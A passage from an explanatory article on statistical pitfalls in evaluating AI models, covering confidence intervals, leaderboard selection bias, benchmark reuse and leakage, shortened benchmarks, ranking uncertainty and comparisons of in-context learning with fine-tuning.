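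AISI calculates a similar time horizon for cyber tasks and has even fewer long ones. Only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. With a perfect score, the usual interval for a percentage has zero width, but the interval for a time horizon has no upper limit, because the data no longer show where the model starts to fail. The Wilson interval for 6 of 6 is 61% to 100%, so those six tasks alone can't establish even an 80% success rate on others of similar length.

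### The people in the comparison are a sample too

METR's horizons also depend on a second small sample, which measures how long its tasks take people. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It estimates that one person's time is within a factor of three of the true value in about 80% of cases. Averaging four people's times would reduce that factor to about 1.65. For tasks that nobody has completed under timed conditions, METR relies mainly on expert estimates, which are within a factor of four of the true value equally often. Only 5 of the 31 longest tasks have measured times. AISI also has only a few measured times for its six longest tasks.

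These errors also bias the result. The longest of a set of noisy estimates tend to be overestimates, so METR's longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels, and its highest horizons are probably too long. METR tried to measure the effect by adding more noise to the task lengths, recording how the horizons changed, and extrapolating back to no noise. This reduced the horizon for Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 7 hours 40 minutes. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain, and for the strongest models it can't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. The published intervals don't include this source of error.

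Benchmarks that rank models against people have the same difficulty. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) adapts a detective board game in which players read evidence in stages and answer open questions about the case. Leelawat and Griffin report that AI models rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5% over nine months of 2025.

A claim about the top 5% of people in general depends on how many people took part. If the participants are a random sample, the share that a model beats is an ordinary percentage, so the Wilson interval applies.

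| People in the comparison group | People the model beats | 95% interval for the share of all such people it would beat |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 57% to 100% |
| 20 | 19 | 76% to 99% |
| 100 | 95 | 89% to 98% |

A model that beats all five people in a group of five might therefore be only slightly better than the typical person. The table also assumes that everyone's score is exact, but if each person solves only a few cases, luck can change the order of the group. Testing the model on more cases would measure its score more precisely but would not reduce the uncertainty from having so few people.

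## When the number of test questions changes the reported score

Because the expected value of a plain average is the same at every $n$, plotting the score against $n$ gives readers almost no information beyond the error bar. The curve can also make the score look more settled than it is. Suppose a model with a true accuracy of 80% answers 1,000 questions in random order. After 900 questions, its running score will usually be within half a point of its final score, because the two scores share those 900 questions. The final score still has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a flat end to the curve is no evidence that the score is close to $\mu$.

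The expected score can depend on $n$ in other cases, such as when an evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop testing, picks the best of many scores, reuses the same questions, or reports something other than an average.

### Stopping when the score looks good

Suppose an evaluator asks a model 100 questions, and the model's true accuracy is 80%. If the model scores at least 80%, the evaluator stops and reports that score. Otherwise, the evaluator asks 100 more questions and reports the average over all 200. The expected reported score is 80.8%, because the evaluator reports a high first score unchanged but averages a low one with a second score that is usually higher.

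The effect on comparisons is larger. Suppose two models are equally good, and an evaluator compares them after every 100 questions, up to 1,000. If the evaluator stops as soon as the difference exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the chance of wrongly finding a difference is about 19% instead of 5%. Choosing $n$ in advance avoids the problem. An evaluator who wants to compare the models ten times can instead raise the threshold to about 2.56 standard errors, which brings the chance back to 5%.

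### The best of many scores

A leaderboard draws attention to its top score, which is partly a reward for luck. Suppose that $J$ equally good models take the same test, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between their scores. The expected top score is approximately

$$\mu + c_J \times SE \times \sqrt{1-\rho}$$

where $c_J$ is the expected largest value among $J$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two models, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100. The correlation matters because an easy set of questions raises every model's score together, and only the remaining luck helps one model to beat another. Here are the results for 20 models with a true accuracy of 80%.

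| Test questions ($n$) | Expected top score, independent scores | Expected top score, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 87.5% | 85.3% |
| 1,000 | 82.4% | 81.7% |
| 10,000 | 80.7% | 80.5% |

The bias appears only when someone picks out the highest score. Reporting a model's weakest category creates the opposite bias. If a model's true accuracy is 80% in each of 20 categories, and each category has 50 questions, its lowest category score will average about 69%.

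On a real leaderboard the models differ in ability, and a clear leader owes little to luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the bias in the top score from the scores on individual questions. For SWE-bench Verified, with 173 models and 500 tasks, the method draws 268 tasks at random with replacement, ranks the models on those tasks, and records how far the winner's score exceeds the same model's score on all 500. It repeats this 5,000 times, averages the excess, and scales the average down to the noise level of the full test. The draws are smaller than the benchmark because the observed gaps between closely matched models are mostly noise, and full-size draws would treat those gaps as real. Smaller draws are noisier, so those models change places more freely, as they would on a fresh test.

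The two models tied for the lead scored 79.2%, and the method lowers this to 78.3%. Across 14 benchmarks the adjustment at the top ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, and it exceeded 1 point on seven of them. Xu and colleagues checked the method by ranking models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the top score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. (Their theory assumes that tasks are independent draws, which is doubtful for SWE-bench, although they report that other ways of resampling gave broadly similar adjustments.)

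They also point out that the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and that seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated 0.9-point inflation. Those seven may still be real improvements, because the previous leader's score was inflated too, so part of the bias cancels in the difference. A paired interval for the two models would be a better test of each new record, as long as it accounts for the number of models tested.

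A developer who picks the best of 20 versions of its own model can avoid the bias by choosing the version on one set of questions and reporting its score on another. The alternative is to reduce the bias with a much larger test. In the example above, lowering the expected inflation to 1 point would take about 5,600 questions if the versions' scores are independent and about 2,800 if their correlation is 0.5.

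### Using the same test again and again

Reusing a test inflates scores more when people build new models in response to earlier scores. Even random guessing can produce a score above 50% this way. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions and someone submits 101 sheets of random answers. After seeing the scores, the guesser reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all 101 sheets on each question. The majority vote scores about 60% on that test, while the best single sheet would have scored only about 54%. With 10,000 questions, the majority vote would score about 53%, so a larger test is harder to exploit.

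Researchers worried that something similar, though less deliberate, had happened to the standard image-recognition benchmarks after years of use. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two of them, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as possible. Accuracy fell by 3–15% on CIFAR-10 and 11–14% on ImageNet, according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026). But *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) explains that improvements on the old tests largely carried over to the new ones. If researchers had merely been fitting their models to the old tests, the later models would have lost most of their lead. Accuracy more likely fell because the new images differed somewhat from the old ones.

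There are a few explanations for why reuse did so little harm. One is that competing models tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves less independent luck to select from. Another concerns how little information passes from the test to the developer. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* describes a proposal by Arora and Zhang to ask how long a message it would take to specify a model to an expert who knows the field but has never seen the test results. A message of $b$ bits can pick out at most $2^b$ models. With at least 95% probability, none of those models has a test accuracy that exceeds its true accuracy by more than

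$$\sqrt{\frac{b\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

With 50,000 test questions, this limit is 1.0 point for 10 bits and 2.7 points for 100 bits. A developer who used the test only to choose a few settings can specify the model in a short message. The guesser in the example above would need 101 bits to say which of the 101 sheets to reverse.

A third explanation is that developers respond mainly to clear improvements over the previous best, and so learn little about the noise in the test. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) shows, using controlled attacks on snapshots of four language-model benchmarks, that this protection can fail when a benchmark reports several criteria and users can weight them as they like. The reassuring result for image classifiers may therefore not apply to language models, whose benchmarks often report many scores at once, although the attacks do not show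 how often the protection fails in ordinary development.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that, across 20 benchmarks, some base language models (models with pretraining but no later fine-tuning) could reproduce complete test questions and reference answers that were absent from their input. Giving those questions no credit lowered some scores substantially and changed the ranking. The test had leaked into the training data, and a larger test doesn't reduce the effect on the score if the same share of questions has leaked. Suppose that a model can solve 60% of new questions and has memorised the answers to 10% of the test. It will score 64% at any $n$. Giving the memorised questions no credit lowers this to 54%, which is too harsh because the model could have solved some of them anyway. Excluding them gives 60%, provided that they were no easier or harder than the rest.

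### Scores that are not averages

Some measures are biased even if the evaluator fixes $n$ in advance, tests one model and uses fresh questions. The obvious formula for pass@k is one of them. Another is expected calibration error, which compares a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. A well-calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers to which it gives 80% confidence. The usual estimate sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

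$$\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. The trouble comes from the absolute value. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, its accuracy in a bin will be a little above or below its confidence by chance. Without the absolute value these gaps would tend to cancel, but with it they all count as error.

A perfectly calibrated model whose confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 100%, with its predictions grouped into ten equally full bins, has a true calibration error of zero.

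| Test questions ($n$) | Expected calibration error reported |
|---|---|
| 100 | about 10 points |
| 1,000 | 3.2 points |
| 10,000 | 1.0 point |

A plot against $n$ shows the reported error falling steadily even though the model stays the same. So two models are not comparable on this measure if one answered 100 questions and the other 10,000. Using four times as many bins would also double the bias at any given $n$.

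An evaluator can't simply subtract the figures in the table. If a model's confidence is 20 points too high in every bin, for example, chance rarely changes the sign of the gap, so there is little bias to remove. The evaluator can instead simulate a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences and the same $n$, and check whether the real model does worse. The evaluator can also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Because it is a plain average, its expected value doesn't depend on $n$. However, it doesn't measure calibration alone, because it also improves when a model's confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

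### Benchmarks with most of the questions left out

Testing one model on HELM takes more than 4,000 GPU hours, or over $10,000 in fees, according to *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024). *tinyBenchmarks* tried to predict the full score from about 100 questions per dataset, using item response theory, a method that designers of school and university tests have long used. Like the mixed models above, item response theory treats success as depending on ability and difficulty. It also estimates each question's discrimination, which is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones.

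The method needs the results of earlier models on every question. For MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects, Polo and colleagues had results for 395 models. They used three quarters of these models to fit a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and the abilities it requires. They then sorted the questions into 100 clusters with similar estimates, chose the most central question in each cluster, and weighted it by the cluster's share of the benchmark. A new model answers only those 100 questions. The final estimate combines its weighted score with the statistical model's predictions for the other questions.

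The average error was about 2 points, and for almost every model it was below 4, which is a good result for 100 questions. For a model that scores 70%, 100 random questions would give an average error of about 3.7 points, and it would take about 335 to bring this down to 2. Careful selection therefore accounts for only a factor of three or four in the headline 140-fold reduction in questions. The rest came from accepting a 2-point error.

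*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) chooses different questions for each model. It uses the logit formula from the mixed models, but multiplies the gap between ability and difficulty by the question's discrimination, $g_i$. If $p_i$ is the resulting chance of a correct answer, the question gives $g_i^2\,p_i(1-p_i)$ units of information about ability. This is greatest when the difficulty equals the ability, which gives the model an even chance of answering correctly. With $g_i=1$, such a question gives 0.25 units, while one that the model has a 95% chance of answering correctly gives less than a fifth as much. After every answer, the method updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative question left, so a correct answer usually leads to a harder question.

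Hofmann and colleagues tested this on saved versions of six language models from different stages of pretraining. They predicted a model's rank on one benchmark from its result on another that tests a similar skill. With ten questions, predictions from their ability estimates were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for predictions from accuracy on random questions. With 500 questions, the difference was much smaller (8.3 places against 9.1). These errors are in ranks, not percentage points of accuracy, so they can't be compared with the 2 points above.

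Scores from the adaptive method also varied less from one saved version of a model to the next. Such variation had been a weakness of item response theory. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) had found that estimates from the earlier, fixed selection made training curves noisier. Hofmann and colleagues confirm this but attribute the noise to the fixed selection rather than to item response theory. In their tests with 100 questions, the variation was 30.5 for the tinyBenchmarks selection, 19.8 for random questions and 6.1 for the adaptive method.

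The adaptive method can also stop early once the standard error of the ability estimate is smaller than the typical gap between neighbouring models on a leaderboard. For one model, this took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through. This rule is much safer than stopping when the score looks good, because it depends on how precise the result is.

### When the new model is better than the old ones

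Both methods use earlier models' results to learn about the questions, but people most want to test new models, which may be better than any before. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 ways of estimating a full score from a few questions, on 19 benchmarks with results for at least 84 models each. In one test, they fitted each method to a random three quarters of the models and predicted the scores of the rest. In the other, they fitted it to the weaker half and predicted the scores of the top 30%. The table shows average errors in percentage points for four of the methods.

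| Method | 50 questions, similar models | 50 questions, stronger models | 200 questions, similar models | 200 questions, stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Item response theory | 3.3 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| Regression on the best random subset | 2.7 | 12.8 | 1.4 | 11.1 |
| Random questions with predicted adjustment | 3.3 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

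With 50 questions, regression was the most accurate method for similar models and by far the worst of these four for stronger ones. Adding questions hardly helped, because most of its error was bias. It had learned from weak models how subset scores relate to full scores, and that relationship didn't hold for strong ones.

The item response method in the table, which comes from Polo and colleagues, lost its advantage over random questions but did not collapse. They had tested it on the newest quarter of their models, and it still worked well. The two results are compatible because newer models aren't all better than older ones. Evaluators can also keep adding recent models to the data, as Polo and colleagues recommend. They expect larger errors for a model that fails easy questions while solving hard ones. Even frequent updates can't fully solve the problem for the adaptive method, because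 questions that no earlier model has solved all get the same maximum difficulty. The method therefore can't rank those questions by difficulty when a stronger model arrives.

The last method in the table is safer because it uses predictions only to adjust for whether the sampled questions are easier or harder than the rest. Suppose a model answers 78% of 50 random questions correctly. Its predicted accuracy, based on earlier models, is 74% on those 50 and 70% on the rest of the benchmark. The 50 questions seem to be 4 points easier than the rest, so the method lowers the estimate to roughly 74%. If the predictions are 10 points too low everywhere, the difference is still 4 points and the estimate doesn't change.

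In Zhang and colleagues' results for similar models, regression on 50 questions had an average error of 2.7 points, against 3.3 for 100 random questions. This contradicts their claim that, even for such models, no method beats random sampling with twice as many questions. The claim does hold in their averages for stronger models, and doubling the number of random questions is the simplest way to test a new leading model.

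Researchers have begun to shorten safety tests in the same way. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, a forum post, covers more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and claims to predict a model's performance from 1–3% of them. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the adaptive version. A shortened test may estimate a common failure rate well, but it is poorly suited to finding rare failures. By the rule of three, a model that fails none of 150 independent questions could still have a failure rate of up to 2% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.06% for 5,000 questions.

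### How many positions can a leaderboard separate?

A model's rank depends on the scores of all the other models, so the error bar on its own score doesn't show how uncertain its rank is. Xu and colleagues use the same random draws of tasks to count how often each model lands in each position. On SWE-bench Verified, the two tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-place model came first in 26.4%. The 80% interval for each leader's rank runs from first to sixth. Of the 173 models, 13 form a leading group that the benchmark can't put in order.

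Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, build rank intervals from paired tests of whether each model is better or worse than each of the others. If three of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and nine are significantly worse, its interval runs from fourth to sixth. Each interval needs 14 tests in each direction, so they apply Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. For a 95% interval, the smallest of the 14 p-values in each direction must be below 0.18% (2.5% divided by 14). If it is, the next smallest must be below 2.5% divided by 13, and so on until one fails.

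Neuhof and Benjamini ranked 15 models on 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, using 100 different wordings of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, they could distinguish all 15 ranks. They warn that this analysis ignores the links between answers to the same question or in the same subject, and that its results don't extend to new questions. They then averaged each model's answers within a subject and treated the 57 subjects as the sample. The average scores were the same, but the rank intervals now overlapped, and any of three models could have been fourth.

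Treating the 100 wordings as the sample again gave clearly separated ranks, even with only 57 of them. The ranking therefore depends more on the choice of subjects than on the wording, and adding more wordings would not settle which model is better on subjects outside the test. Some subjects hardly separate the models: in 27 of the 57 subjects, at least 14 of the 15 models could have ranked in the top three.

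These intervals are valid for a model that the reader chose before seeing the results. A reader who instead looks up whichever model came first needs wider intervals that hold for all 15 models at once. Even a reliable difference in rank may be too small to matter. When Neuhof and Benjamini counted one model as better only if the evidence showed it was more than 2 points ahead, the rank intervals overlapped even when they treated all 570,000 answers as separate observations.

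## How in-context learning changes the comparison

Until about 2020, developers usually adapted a language model to a new task by fine-tuning it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples, so a learning curve over $m$ described how people used such models. Most people who use a current model don't train it. They type a request, sometimes with a few solved examples, and the only sample size they control is $s$, the number of examples in the prompt, which is often zero. An evaluator can plot performance against $s$ as easily as against $m$, but it is less clear what the resulting curve measures.

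### GPT-3 and the move to prompts

The comparison changed with GPT-3, which Brown and colleagues tested without fine-tuning in three settings. Zero-shot prompts contained only an instruction, one-shot prompts added one solved example, and few-shot prompts included as many examples as the input could hold, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, the score rose by about 7 points from zero-shot to few-shot, but other tasks responded very differently.

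| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions (facts) | 14.4% | 25.3% | 41.5% |
| Natural Questions (facts) | 14.6% | 23.0% | 29.9% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2% | 72.5% | 86.4% |
| StoryCloze (ending of a story) | 83.2% | 84.7% | 87.7% |
| HellaSwag (ending of a story or instructions) | 78.9% | 78.1% | 79.3% |

The WebQuestions result is hard to explain as ordinary learning. The score nearly tripled, but the solved examples were other questions and could hardly have supplied the facts needed, so GPT-3 must have had most of them already. Brown and colleagues suggest that the style of the questions or answers was unfamiliar to the model. If so, the examples mainly showed it what kind of answer to give.

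GPT-3 scored lower on LAMBADA with one example in the prompt than with none, and higher with many. These scores don't show the effect of the number of examples alone, because the one-shot and few-shot prompts presented each passage as a fill-in-the-blank exercise and the zero-shot prompt did not. The few-shot format raised GPT-3's accuracy by 10 points but lowered that of the smallest model in the family by almost 20. On most tasks, larger models gained more from prompt examples, so a ranking of small and large models can change with $s$.

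GPT-3's input could hold only 2,048 tokens. Later models such as GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 accept up to 128,000, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025). The larger inputs allowed researchers to extend the curves to many more examples. According to *AdapShot* (2026), Agarwal and colleagues made the first systematic study of such "many-shot" prompts in 2024 and found substantial gains from hundreds of examples. *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (2025) lists studies that used thousands of examples or put an entire dataset in the prompt.

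*AdapShot* also describes work by Bertsch and colleagues in which performance kept improving with more examples, especially on tasks with many possible labels. A task with 150 labels, for instance, needs at least 150 examples to show each label once. Bertsch and colleagues also found that the order of the examples mattered less in long prompts.

More recent results are less uniform. *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet* (2025) found that using many examples instead of a few did not improve performance on academic benchmarks. In some of its results, performance fell and more answers were in the wrong format. It used up to 400 examples for mathematics and 250 for the GPQA science questions. One explanation it offers is that strong models already know this material well, so they need only a few examples to draw on it. Zou and colleagues, whose work *AdapShot* also summarises,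 separate tasks that depend on finding examples similar to the question from tasks that require all the examples. Models handled 64,000 tokens of examples on the first kind, but some got worse at 16,000 on the second. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) describes the effect of adding more examples as largely unexplored when the examples include written-out reasoning.

A score at one value of $s$ is therefore a poor guide to the score at another. The same is true of $m$ when learning curves cross, so the two curves can seem like versions of the same thing.

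### Is a prompt example worth a training example?

If prompt examples and training examples were interchangeable, an evaluator could plot both on one axis and say how many training examples a prompt was worth. Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, calculated such numbers, but for prompts that contained no solved examples. During fine-tuning, they wrapped every training example in a template, such as a question with a blank for "yes" or "no". They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning of the same model, in which a newly added layer chooses between numbered classes.

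Let $m_H(y)$ be the number of training examples that ordinary fine-tuning needs to reach accuracy $y$, and $m_P(y)$ the number needed with the prompt. If both methods cover the accuracies from $a$ to $b$, the average advantage of the prompt is

$$\frac{1}{b-a}\int_a^b \left[m_H(y)-m_P(y)\right]dy$$

This is the average horizontal distance between the two learning curves, which in effect compares sample complexities averaged over many targets. Le Scao and Rush also replaced answer words like "yes" and "no" with random first names to find out how much of the advantage came from the words' meaning.

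| Task | Advantage of the prompt (training examples) | Advantage with random names as answers |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 3,506 ± 536 | 3,355 ± 612 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 752 ± 46 | 453 ± 90 |
| RTE (same task as MNLI, much less data) | 282 ± 34 | −122 ± 62 |
| CB (similar task, 250 examples) | 90 ± 2 | 12 ± 1 |
| WiC (same word, same meaning?) | −424 ± 74 | −70 ± 160 |

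The numbers vary too much between tasks to be used as a general conversion rate, and on WiC the prompt made performance worse. Almost all of the benefit on CB came from the answer words, but almost none did on MNLI, probably because the model had enough data there to learn what the names stood for.

The margins of error are probably too small. Le Scao and Rush ran each method four times, recalculated the advantage with one run of each method left out, and used the standard deviation of the results as the margin. The recalculations share most of their runs, so they differ less than fresh experiments would. If the advantage behaved like a plain average over runs, its standard error would be about 1.7 times the reported margin. The curves also plot the best performance reached with a given amount of data or less, so they can't show whether extra data hurts performance.

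Several studies had found that models given solved examples in a prompt coped better than fine-tuned models with questions unlike the examples. But most had the more basic flaw of comparing models of very different sizes, with a very large prompted model, such as GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, set against a fine-tuned one of about 350 million. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, repeated the comparison with equal sizes. They tested both methods on seven models from Meta's OPT family, using 16 labelled examples either in the prompt or as training data for 40 passes. They drew 10 different sets of examples and tried up to three wordings.

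The task was again to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The harder test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words, used to detect models that rely only on shared words. The table gives the average accuracy with fine-tuning minus the average accuracy with prompting, for the same model.

| Model size (parameters) | Examples from RTE, test on HANS | Examples from MNLI, test on HANS |
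|---|---|---|
| 6.7 billion | +12 points | +9 points |
| 13 billion | +11 points | +8 points |
| 30 billion | −2 points | 0 points |

If the researchers had compared a prompted 30-billion-parameter model with a fine-tuned 125-million-parameter model, prompting would have led by 11 points on RTE, mainly because of the difference in size. When the models were the same size, fine-tuning did as well as prompting or better. The gap disappeared at 30 billion parameters, the largest size the researchers could run, so the table doesn't show what happens with larger models.

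In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They gave the model new facts, in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and tested whether it could draw conclusions from them. One dataset has 3,600 short descriptions of invented celebrities. When the training text put a name before its description ("Daphne Barrington is the director of..."), they gave the model the description and asked for the name. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model answered nearly every question correctly. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right because it always chose names that had followed a description in training.

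The advantage of prompting was smaller on the other datasets. One describes 110 categories of animals and objects, with nonsense words in place of the real nouns, verbs and adjectives. Prompting led on reversed statements and simple deductions, but barely led on categories with only one stated fact. Its advantage did not come from more data, since the prompt included only one in eight documents for the largest datasets. The rest were left out because the documents overlapped and longer prompts made the model perform worse.

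The two studies are compatible because they test different kinds of learning. Mosbach and colleagues gave the model examples of a labelling rule, while Lampinen and colleagues gave it facts it needed to answer questions. When the facts are in the prompt, the model can look them up as it reads the question. A fine-tuned model has to recall them from its weights, where it may have stored "A is B" in a form that doesn't help with "B is A".

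Lampinen and colleagues also had a model rephrase the facts and write out what followed from them, then added that text to the training set. In many cases, fine-tuning then outperformed prompting on the same source data. This took more computation but no newly collected facts, so the number of source examples alone doesn't determine what a model can learn from them.

### Recognising a task or learning it

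A dispute about whether in-context learning is really learning underlies these comparisons. Brown and colleagues chose the term without claiming to know whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or only recognises one from its training.

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, conclude from a theoretical analysis that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. They assume that the pretraining text is a mixture of many hidden tasks and prove, under some further conditions, that a model can pick up such a task from a limited number of prompt examples.

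Suppose that a model's pretraining included 1,000 yes-or-no tasks, that the prompt contains one of them, and that each example has a 50% chance of ruling out any given wrong task. Ten examples would leave about one wrong candidate on average, and 20 would leave about 0.001. The learning curve would therefore rise quickly and then flatten, because further examples would have almost nothing left to rule out. With a thousand times as many candidate tasks, the model would need only about ten more examples.

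De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that in-context learning counts as learning mathematically, but that only experiments can show what kind. His experiments try to account for memorisation, pretraining, prompt wording, and differences between the examples and the test. A blog post on joshuaberkowitz.us, *Is In-Context Learning*, gives the scale as four models, nine tasks and 1.89 million predictions per model. Dickson (2025), in *LLM in-context learning (ICL) is learning, but not how you think*, summarises the result as real but brittle learning that depends on surface patterns. Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, similarly find more than memorisation of the training text, but less than an independent algorithm for manipulating symbols.

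An evaluator can plot a curve over $s$ without settling the dispute, but the correct interpretation of the curve depends on the outcome. If the examples only identify the task, a curve that is flat after ten examples gives little information about how the model would perform on a task it had never seen.

### Labelled examples missing from the count

Someone with only five labelled examples often couldn't obtain a reported "five-shot" score, though the label suggests they could, because the researchers used many more examples to choose the prompt. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (Perez, Kiela and Cho, 2021) measures how well models perform when the prompt is chosen without those extra examples.

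Perez and colleagues used LAMA, a test of factual recall with 41 kinds of relation, such as where a person was born. They had about 12 wordings of the prompt for each relation. A researcher with only five labelled examples can still compare the wordings by cross-validation. The researcher gives the model four examples, tests it on the fifth, and repeats this until each example has been tested. Perez and colleagues also tried description length, which measures how well the model predicts each example from the ones before it. Because the order of examples affects the results, they averaged over all 120 orders of the five.

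On average, prompts chosen in either way scored 5 to 7 points below the best prompt. They closed only 20% to 40% of the gap between an average prompt and the best. With the largest GPT-3 model, cross-validation picked the best wording 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random choice. Using up to 40 examples brought no consistent improvement on the models tested.

The true loss may be somewhat smaller than 5 to 7 points. Perez and colleagues appear to have picked the best prompt by its accuracy on the same 120 test examples used to score it, so its score is partly due to luck, as with the top model on a leaderboard. If 12 prompts all had a true accuracy of 40%, the highest score would average about 3 points above that, even with a correlation of 0.8 between their scores. Real prompts differ in quality, so luck would inflate the highest score by less.

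Hidden examples can also change which method appears best. ADAPET, a method for fine-tuning on 32 examples, averaged 77.2% on a set of language tasks when Perez and colleagues chose its settings on held-out data. That put it slightly above two earlier methods, at 76.8% and 74.1%. When they chose the settings using only the 32 examples, ADAPET fell to about 73%, below both. (The earlier methods may have had hidden help of their own.)

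Even a zero-shot score can depend on labelled data. OpenAI reported high zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet for its image classifier CLIP. Perez and colleagues noticed from CLIP's published code that OpenAI had tuned the prompts and category names on ImageNet's training set of 1.28 million images. OpenAI credited the prompts with a gain of 5%.

Perez and colleagues therefore ask researchers to count every example that influenced any choice, including the prompt, the settings and the design of the method. If $v$ examples influenced those choices, the score should be plotted at $s+v$, or at $m+v$ for fine-tuning. By this rule, the best five-shot prompt on LAMA should be plotted at 125 examples. Many of GPT-3's few-shot scores would also move to the right, because Brown and colleagues tried several values of $s$ on development data where they could and used the best one for the test.

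The fair comparison by Mosbach and colleagues has the same weakness. In their main figures, they saved each fine-tuned model at several stages and kept the one that scored best on the harder test, which takes more labelled examples than the stated 16. For the results in the table above, they instead chose the stage by performance on ordinary questions. This avoids selecting on the harder test, but it also needs labelled data. They also found that 50 random examples from the harder test were enough to tell the good stages from the bad ones, which is few for an evaluation but about three times the size of the training set.

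Researchers can count the examples they used, but they usually can't count what the model saw in pretraining. Suppose that pretraining is equivalent to $m_0$ examples of a task, and that the error after $s$ prompt examples is $1/\sqrt{m_0+s}$. Model A has $m_0 = 25$ and model B has $m_0 = 100$.

| Prompt examples ($s$) | Error of A | Error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| 75 | 10.0% | 7.6% |
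| 300 | 5.5% | 5.0% |

Both models follow the same curve from different starting points. At $s=0$, B's error is already what A's will be after 75 examples, so B looks like the better model. Those first 75 examples cut A's error by 10 points and B's by only 2.4, so A looks like the faster learner. Without knowing $m_0$, a reader can't tell from the plot whether the models learn at different rates or only start at different points on the same curve. A flat curve may come from a model that can't learn the task or from one that had already learned it before the first example.

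Removing every test question from the pretraining data would solve only part of the problem, because a model would still learn what a quiz question looks like from other quizzes with answers. Brown and colleagues tried to remove the test questions from GPT-3's data, but a bug left some in, and training the model again would have cost too much. They judged the effect on most scores to be small.

### When the zero-shot score is enough

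Many readers do not care how a model became good at a task. Someone who buys a coding assistant wants working code and will usually ask for it without supplying solved examples. The zero-shot score, reported with its standard error, measures performance under those conditions. It may also be the fairest comparison with people. Brown and colleagues note that we often give a person only an instruction or a single example, although they add that some instructions are too vague even for people.

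François Chollet objects to treating such scores as a measure of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the new tasks differ from those it has met. Skill is the result of that process. With unlimited training data, a developer can produce high skill at any number of tasks in a system that barely generalises. A measure of intelligence must therefore control for prior knowledge and experience, which a single score does not do.

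ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that grew out of this idea, scores learning efficiency. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover what the actions do and what counts as winning. In *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisation behind the benchmark equates using actions efficiently with learning efficiently, and hopes the score will allow the first formal comparison between people and AI.

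As the *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) paper explains, an AI agent's score for a completed level depends on how many actions it took compared with a human baseline. *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scorer, writes the rule as a formula. If the agent took $a$ actions, and $h$ is the upper-median number among first-time human players who completed the level, the score is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\;\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

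An agent that takes 100 actions on a level where the baseline is 10 scores 1%, and one that takes twice the baseline scores 25%. Unfinished levels score zero. A game's score is the average of its level scores, with each level weighted by its number, so it can't exceed the completed levels' share of the total weight. Here is how the rule works for a game with five levels, whose weights add up to 15.

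| Levels completed | Actions, relative to the baseline | Score for the game |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 | the same | 100% |
| All 5 | twice as many | 25% |
| First 3 | the same | 40% |
| First 3 | half as many | 40% |

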